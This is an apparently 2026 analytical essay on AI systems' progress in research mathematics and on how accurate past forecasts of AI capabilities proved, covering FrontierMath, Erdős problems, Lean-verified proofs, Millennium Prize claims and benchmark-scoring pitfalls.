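Research mathematics deals with problems that nobody has solved yet, unlike MATH, the Putnam and the Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems all have known solutions. In November 2024 the best AI systems solved at most 2% of the problems on a new test of research-level mathematics. Two years later, a mathematician working with an AI model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

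### How research differs from contests

A contest setter guarantees that each problem has a fairly short solution using known methods, but a research problem may have no such solution, and a proof can take years to find and run to hundreds of pages. Mathematicians also have to choose what to work on, and a good problem is hard enough for the answer to matter but not so hard that nobody can make progress.

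Models also have less to learn from. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner and one of four mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed around the end of 2024, said that in many research areas only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. Mathematicians also publish their successful proofs and leave out the failed attempts, so papers contain few examples of how people learn from failure. Tao thought the models of the time were very bad at learning from failure.

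### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. In one sample problem, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties. Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. FrontierMath therefore tests advanced knowledge and long calculations, but it doesn't require proofs, and the answers are already known.

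None of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Tao called the ones he saw "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real expert in the area would take something like a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had no idea how to solve the problems he looked at. Neither mathematician predicted how many years the benchmark would last, so their remarks can't be scored. But Tao's "near term" turned out to be short, as the record stood at 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December.

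That score warrants some caution because OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions. It also had access to the problems and most of the solutions.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, Epoch AI reports. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have been about 17 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, as of October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, well above what any single system could solve.

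### Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Scores on Tier 4 rose much faster than scores on the original set.

| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | – |
| Before GPT-5.2 | 19% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| January 2026 | 31% (15 of 48) | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| September 2026 | 97.6%, on a corrected set | GPT-6 Astra |

The January figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

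Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. This made the jump look a little bigger than it was. If GPT-5.2 Pro had failed all five removed problems, dropping them would have raised its score to about 35% (15 of 43). Correcting the benchmark's wrong answers to the remaining problems could have raised it further, but probably not close to 97.6%.

The accurate AI Digest forecast doesn't show that anyone foresaw this, because respondents answered it before Tier 4 existed. Trend extrapolation would have come fairly close, though. A straight line through the scores for July 2025 and January 2026 gives 66% for September. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, however, so it makes more sense to extend the odds of solving a problem. These rose from 5:95 to 31:69 in six months, a factor of about 8.5. Eight more months at that rate gives

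(31 ÷ 69) × 8.5^(8/6) ≈ 7.8,

or a score of about 89%. This projection is shaky because the starting score represents only two or three problems. Starting from 2% gives 97%, and starting from 8% gives 80%. Still, by January 2026 a forecaster with two data points and the right curve had good reason to expect Tier 4 to be nearly finished by the autumn.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on his website, erdosproblems.com. AI companies began using them to show off their models. In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that this evidence was hard to interpret because companies announced successes but not failures, and often didn't say how much they had spent or how much mathematicians had helped. It was also unclear how much of a solution had already been published.

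Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to fix most of this. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean in one attempt, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems tested solved none.

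By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes solutions by any method, so the rise from 2 to 17 does not measure two months of progress in AI. It also includes attempts with bigger budgets, which can make a large difference. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem at several million dollars, roughly 10,000 times the limit for an Erdős problem.

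### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean will not accept a proof with a missing step, but someone still has to check that it proves the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write this for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a statement, though no valid proof of it could exist.

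Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore needs to know that:

- the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper;
- the code compiles;
- the code proves that statement and not some other one;
- the proof is valid, and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

Compiling a formal proof can be a lot of work. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. A blogger who tried to compile it ran out of memory, and succeeded only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent.

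This gives three levels of evidence. A result is claimed if it has only a written argument that outsiders haven't confirmed, formally proved if Lean accepts the code, and verified if outsiders have also confirmed all four points.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, though some results are only partial. Publishing the number of attempts addresses one of Tao's complaints. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The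 company said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this as unverified until they can try the model themselves.

About 290 of the manuscripts' theorems came with Lean code, but Xena found that in around 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. That leaves about 250 main theorems with a formal proof, and by 12 November nobody had systematically checked them on all four points. The rest were claims without formal proofs. A sign error had already led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

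### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official rules allow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

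Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the agents' approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built solutions out of infinitely many layers. Their solutions reached infinite speed, but the force those solutions required wasn't smooth enough for the prize. OpenAI's staff also helped guide the search by moving ideas between groups of agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with the help of OpenAI's tools, questioned whether the company had benefited from his drafts. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen them.

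A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal proof is still valid, but it is not evidence that the written one is correct.

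The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is better. The hypothesis says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He chose the approach, and wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

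The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Specialists had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard library before Alpöge's proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others. Nobody has read the whole argument, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand parts of it.

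| Result | Announced in 2026 | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Verified |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Formally proved; Clay said it had "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it |
| Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Formally proved; five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the code fits the problem |
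| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Claimed |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Claimed; a data file needed to check it is missing |

The Yang–Mills result covers only half of that Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's physicists published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

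### The forecasts

The LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That now looks almost certain to resolve as "yes", for a Brier score of 0.16. The score hides how early the result came. If the panel thought success equally likely in each of the fifteen or so years, given that it hadn't happened yet, the chance for any one year was

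1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%.

Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and most mathematicians accept it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. If a ruling has to wait for the prize, it therefore cannot come before late 2028.

The 2016 survey is harder to score. Its most distant milestone, with a median forecast of 50 years (2066), required AI to routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems good enough for a top journal. AI systems have clearly made great progress on proving theorems. But people supplied the problems for these results. Riemann posed one in 1859, Erdős posed others, and OpenAI gave its model a list of 4,000. None of the results shows that AI can choose questions that mathematicians would want answered, so on a strict reading the milestone has not been met. Even if AI doesn't reach it until 2036, the median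 forecast will have been 30 years too late.

Two of the mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed around the end of 2024 gave rough dates. Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, guessed "about ten years or so" until AI overtakes humans at research, and that forecast is still open. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Astra's two Erdős solutions count against that forecast, since no human guided them, though he may have meant something broader than settling a conjecture that someone else had posed and translated into Lean. He also expected people and AI to work together for a long period, which describes much of 2026. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research.

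Tao expected AI to help mathematicians translate proofs into Lean within about five years. His forecast was too cautious, as AI systems were producing millions of lines of Lean less than two years after he made it.

Other remarks gave no date by which to check them. The Week's *Proof* quotes the Fields medallist Alain Connes as saying in 2000 that the Millennium problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". In January 2026 Epoch AI was still discussing with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, whether AI could ever solve one. People inside OpenAI also seem to have been unsure. On 1 August its researcher Noam Brown wrote that an early version of Astra had solved "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. After the Navier–Stokes announcement five weeks later, he said the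 company hadn't expected its newer model to solve any either.

The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official statement, guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". For the first half, OpenAI's model was able to build on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, but Witten believes nothing similar exists for the second.

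## Which capabilities came early or late, and how far the scores can be trusted

The largest forecasting errors went in both directions. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years before researchers expected, while the million driverless Teslas promised for 2020 still don't exist. The table lists the main cases, roughly in order from furthest ahead of forecast to furthest behind. A strong record means a dated probability or score, with wording fixed in advance and little dispute about the result. A fair record is less complete or leaves more room for argument, and a weak one is a remark or a company promise.

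| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Researchers, 2016: 2051 | December 2025 | About 25 years early | Fair: few answers, loose wording |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city | Rodney Brooks, 2018: not before 2032 | 2024 | At least 8 years early | Fair: no probability, disputed ruling |
| Beat the best Go players | Coulom, 2014: "maybe ten years" | March 2016 | 8 years early | Weak: one remark |
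| Write good Python for simple algorithms | Researchers, 2016: 2026 | By February 2023 | At least 3 years early | Fair: few answers |
| Average of 85 on hard protein shapes | AlQuraishi, 2018: four years, if the trend held | November 2020 | 2 years early | Weak: one conditional forecast |
| MATH score, June 2022 | Contestants, 2021: 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low | Strong |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% | Yes | Brier score 0.95 | Strong |
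| 80% time horizon a year after o3 | METR's long-run trend: 75 minutes | 186 minutes | Too low by a factor of 2.5 | Fair: METR changed its tasks |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Fair: outdated starting figure |
| Human-level error on ImageNet | No dated forecast known | 2015 | – | None |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point | Strong |
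| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Researchers, 2016: mid-2026 | April 2026 | About on time | Fair: few answers |
| MATH score, June 2023 | Steinhardt, 2022: 73% | 69.6% | 3 points too high | Strong |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | Fair: faulty test problems |
| Image model passes the five-prompt test by the end of 2023 | Metaculus, 2022: 90% | No | Brier score 0.81 | Strong |
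| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Researchers, 2016: late 2021 | Not met by February 2023 | Over a year late | Fair: few answers |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | Researchers, 2016: mid-2020 | Not met by February 2023 | Over 2 years late | Fair: little sign anyone tried hard |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | Musk, 2019: 2020 | 1,507 registered in November 2026 | At least 6 years late | Weak: company promise |

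All the strong records date from 2021 or later and concern tasks done on a screen. The evidence on machines in the physical world consists of one survey, one roboticist's list and many promises by carmakers.

### Screen against physical world

The 2016 survey gives limited support to the idea, suggested by driverless cars and laundry, that AI runs ahead of forecasts on screen tasks and behind them on physical ones. According to Levermore, five of the survey's milestones were past their median dates and still unmet by February 2023. Only one of them, laundry, needed a robot. The others were telephone banking and three computer games: Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, and Atari after 20 minutes' practice.

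The running forecast was almost exactly right. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) covers the race that resolved it. The survey had only three tasks for physical robots, which is too few to support a general rule. One came on time, one came late, and the LEGO task is probably late too.

The XPT offers a wider comparison because it also asked about climate technology. Its forecasters overestimated progress there, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

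| Measure, 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. So the superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance were not pessimistic about all technology. Both climate technologies need companies to build expensive plants, which fits the idea that physical progress is slower than people expect.

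In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Some of the AI experts' lead may therefore come from an optimism about their own field that happened to prove right.

### Average scores against reliability

A model that scores 80% on a benchmark fails one problem in five, and a driverless car with that failure rate would be useless. Perhaps high average scores come earlier than forecast and dependable performance later.

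In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored these forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
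| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a mostly coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
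| Designing games | Make a visual novel as good as the poorest ones that sell | Probably met | Make a text adventure as good as an admired one, with ten hours of play | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Her probabilities imply five successes for the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. By then, three had occurred, or four if the mathematics paper counts. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics about on track.

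The wedding is the clearest failure, and Cotra expected weak reliability and judgement to be a serious obstacle in a project of that size. Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent handles each step correctly 99% of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The difficulty of a task depends on whether mistakes can be undone as well as on its length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, but a player who loses a battle in that game can go back and try again. If an agent planning a wedding books the wrong date, the couple may lose the venue.

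Some measures of reliability have also improved faster than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that by May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon, which requires a model to succeed four times in five, had almost reached the level that the LEAP experts expected at the end of the year. Olympiad gold in 2025 required five complete proofs with no lost points. The distinction between capability and reliability seems to matter mainly where a failure rate of one in a hundred is still too high, as in driving, or where mistakes can't be undone.

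### Benchmarks against use

A benchmark score can overstate how much of a model's work people would accept. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automatic checks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked maintainers of such software whether they would accept passing fixes written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% means that maintainers would accept about 30% of the fixes as submitted. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on the models, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

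The effect of AI on programmers' speed has also disappointed some forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that AI had sped up AI companies' own software research less than the scenario predicted. The team had lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was close to its original one for the beginning. The evidence is thin and inconsistent. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of a factor of two.

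Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 fairly well, but Epoch AI found that their record was more mixed on questions about money, public opinion and risk.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
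| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Its persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% | Category removed |

Revenue was the largest surprise. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Part of the blame belongs to the survey, which gave a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected the stated $4.7 billion to grow by a factor of 3.4, and the same growth from the true figure would have given

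6.4 × (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ $21.8 billion.

The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the error, and actual growth by a factor of 4.8 accounts for the rest. *AI 2027* did better on this question. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

Customers were paying nearly twice as much for AI as a group of unusually optimistic forecasters had expected. This is a problem for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI becomes impressive quickly and useful slowly, although revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a company may pay for tools that don't save it any time.

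They overestimated public concern about AI, as measured by a regular Gallup poll. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push the share of people naming AI above 5%. The question measures what is uppermost in people's minds, so someone worried about AI may still name inflation. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would mean two more people naming AI.

The risk questions depended on what OpenAI decided to report as well as on what its models could do. The rating for chemical and biological risks could rise if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. These respondents also doubted the second, which is apparently how the rating rose.

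Among the milestones for public use of AI, one came early, one came late and several fell in between. Assuming that use lags behind benchmark scores would have led to correct forecasts about bug fixes and public concern, but badly wrong ones about revenue.

### Remembered surprises and missing milestones

People have more reason to write about forecasts that fail than about accurate ones, such as researchers' correct forecast of three years for poker. About seven weeks after making her 2026 forecasts, Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), on how conservative her software forecasts already looked. She later marked all ten forecasts because she believed another had failed, the one giving a 20% chance of a publishable mathematics paper. Few people mark all their forecasts, including those that are on track, as she did.

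Milestones that haven't arrived yet cause a less obvious bias. Suppose forecasts are unbiased and give each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over that period. The median forecast for each is then ten years. After five years, two or three milestones will have arrived. Anyone who lists the errors then will find two or three early arrivals and no late ones, because no median date has passed. The forecasters will look too cautious, although about five milestones will eventually come late.

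In the 2016 survey, fifteen milestones had a median forecast of exactly ten years. Levermore judged that six of them had arrived by February 2023. None of the fifteen could have been late by then, because their median dates fell in 2026. Of the eight milestones with medians of 5.5 years or less, four had arrived.

A fairer test compares how many tasks had been achieved at 5.5 years, the point Levermore scored, with how many the forecasters' probabilities implied. The figures below assume that each task's probability rises in a straight line between its 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

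| Median forecast | Milestones | Arrivals implied | Arrivals on Levermore's rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Ten years | 15 | 2.3 | 6 |

On these rulings, the ten-year milestones came faster than forecast. But three of the six that arrived are doubtful, namely those about open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer, and explaining moves in a game. If a strict judge rejected them, three milestones would have arrived, compared with the 2.3 implied by the forecasts, and there would be almost no sign of bias in either group.

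A related problem is that forecasters prefer milestones they can define precisely, such as a score on a mathematics test, to ones that are hard to state and check, such as "good judgement in running a project". Cotra points out that precisely defined tasks tend to be easier for AI, so lists of milestones probably make progress look faster than it is across work in general.

### "Feasible" against "done"

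The 2016 survey asked what was feasible, which is harder to judge than what somebody has done, because a task can be feasible before anyone does it. Levermore allowed an extra year for this, which matters in close cases. Laundry was more than a year past its median date when he marked it, but after subtracting the extra year, he could say only that it was a few months late.

The survey's milestone of creating a top-forty song, which had a median date of mid-2026, shows how far apart the two standards can be. That summer "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, entered the Hot 100, the main American singles chart. An executive at the AI music company Treblo seems to have confirmed that its software generated the song, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026). The music writer Jaime Brooks wrote in *On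 America's First AI-Generated Chart Hit* that it was at number 58 after seven weeks.

Number 58 is short of the top forty, but a song's chart position also depends on the performer's fame and on legal complaints. A year earlier "I Run", by the British duo Haven, was close to entering the Hot 100 with a vocal made partly by AI. Spotify and other services removed it after a complaint that the voice resembled the singer Jorja Smith's. A judge might reasonably decide that AI can make a song good enough for the top forty, but if the milestone requires an actual chart position, it had not been met by that August.

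Cotra had the same trouble scoring the birthday party forecast. AI seemed to have every skill the job required, but she knew of no case in which it had done the whole job. Of the two AI models she used to help score the forecasts, one answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it hadn't happened.

### Wording

Researchers gave AI either a 50% or a 27.5% chance of producing a top-forty song within ten years, depending on how the survey put the question. If a judge rules that AI succeeded in time, the first answer has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.53. If not, the scores are 0.25 and 0.08. The researchers can therefore look more or less accurate depending on which half of them a scorer picks.

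The effect is common but not universal. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten tasks and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five and an earlier one for two, and made no difference for three.

The survey's most ambitious questions produced a larger inconsistency. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 40 years away. Their median for the full automation of all occupations was 90 years away, AI Impacts reports, although the first would make the second possible. If both happen in 2080, the first forecast will have been decades too early and the second decades too late, so the survey will look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on which question is scored.

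A forecaster can also publish two versions of one forecast by accident. The graph of time horizons that accompanied *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew in 2025 at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, which means the graph's forecast was about 50% too fast. The same growth was 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the team's actual model, so the model's forecast was almost exactly right.

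### Deadlines, rules and starting figures

If Google had announced Minerva one day later, the MATH record on the contest's first deadline would still have been about 7%. The forecasters would then have overpredicted it by about 6 points instead of underpredicting it by 38, without understanding AI any better. Asking for scores on several dates reduces the effect of this kind of luck, and the later MATH results confirm that the forecasters had been far too cautious.

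Rules about tools can matter as much. The system that scored 84.3% on MATH by running code came too late to affect the June 2023 question, but it matters for judging the June 2024 forecasts. The XPT experts' median forecast for June 2024 was 80%. That was too low if code is allowed, because the record was then at least 84.3%. Without code, the record was at least 69.6%, so the forecast could have been too high or too low.

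The number of attempts can cause similar confusion. OpenAI's o3 was reported to score 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024, and Epoch AI used that as the survey's starting point. But *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) treated that score as the best of five attempts and put the record at 62%, because the survey's rules allowed only one attempt. On that basis, the gain in 2025 was 19 points rather than nine, which makes the median forecast of 88% look considerably better than a forecast of no progress.

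Respondents were also working from an outdated figure for Cybench. The survey gave the record as 35%, but the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. That mistake may explain some of the 20-point underprediction.

Sometimes the final result changes too. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said they would have to rule the question about OpenAI's risk rating for chemical and biological threats ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch AI's final table lists the answer as "yes". Including that question raises the average Brier score for the risk forecasts from 0.14 across two questions to 0.26 across three, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

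A median can also be right by accident. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, within a point of the result, but OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two.

People who judge forecasts often have a stake in the result. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was in charge of the survey's rulings and chose its scoring method, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. The *AI 2027* team also graded its own scenario. It averaged the results by category and put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the team thought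 gave that subject too much weight. That reasoning is sensible, and the team published both figures.

### Faulty test problems

When a test marks correct answers as wrong, even a perfect system can't reach 100%. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, cutting its hardest tier from 48 usable problems to 43. If the five removed problems were impossible to answer correctly, the highest possible score before the correction was 43 out of 48, or about 90%. A forecast of 95% would then have looked too optimistic because of mistakes in the test.

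FrontierMath scores can also overstate the mathematical ability the problems were meant to test. Epoch AI says that a model can sometimes reach the right answer through an informal argument that falls well short of a proof.

SWE-bench Verified has two faults that push its score in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Its checks come from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such checks can be too strict and reject a fix that solves the problem in another way. METR's finding about maintainers shows that they can also be too lenient.

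### One model, many questions

GPT-4 set the June 2023 record on MMLU, and a version of it set the record on MATH. GPT-4 also got an A on Caplan's economics exam and led Barnett to concede his bet. All four results depended on how good one model turned out to be, so they aren't separate tests of people's forecasts.

The usual correction for this is simple. If there are n questions and the errors on any two have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

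n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. The XPT had four questions on AI progress whose results surprised both groups: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad gold. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, they count as

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 questions.

The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI therefore rests on the equivalent of one or two independent results.

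## Why forecasters missed, and whether to correct for it now

The forecasting errors since 2012 have several causes. Some forecasters ignored a trend they could have extended, while the 2021 contestants who forecast MATH scores had almost no trend to extend. The remedy depends on the cause. Forecasters whose dates are consistently late should move them earlier, and those whose intervals are too narrow should widen them, but those who lacked unpublished information can do little about it.

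### Trends that forecasters didn't extend

In 2017 Grace and colleagues pointed out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been remarkably regular. AI systems' performance at games and computer vision showed similar trends. People who forecast from how hard a task looks make no use of this regularity. Yamashita used it in 2011 to forecast progress in Go and was off by about a year. Many people whose forecasts for Cybench scores were too low had reasoned from the difficulty of its hacking tasks.

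But trends can also mislead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. Forecasters expected the number of papers on language processing to keep growing, and their forecast for 2021 was 19% too high. They also expected graphics chips in January 2022 to offer three times as much performance per dollar as they did. Shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

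Growth can also speed up. Epoch AI found from written explanations that many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025. Tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

### Simple rules against forecasters

Over the XPT's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that group medians did better, with weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The participants did have some skill, since the average score for a sample of educated members of the public would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

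This result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The no-change rule is almost unbeatable on rare events. If it assigns zero probability to an attack and the attack doesn't happen, it scores perfectly, while a forecaster who sensibly allowed a 3% chance scores slightly worse.

On AI benchmarks the no-change rule does badly. The MATH record was 50.3% in mid-2022, and the XPT figures suggest that it was between 80% and 95% two years later. Assuming no change would therefore have given an error of at least 30 points, while the experts' median of 80% was at most 15 points off. A straight trend line fails in the other direction. The record had been rising by 2.9 points a month, and two more years of that would give

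50.3 + 24 × 2.9 ≈ 120%,

which is impossible.

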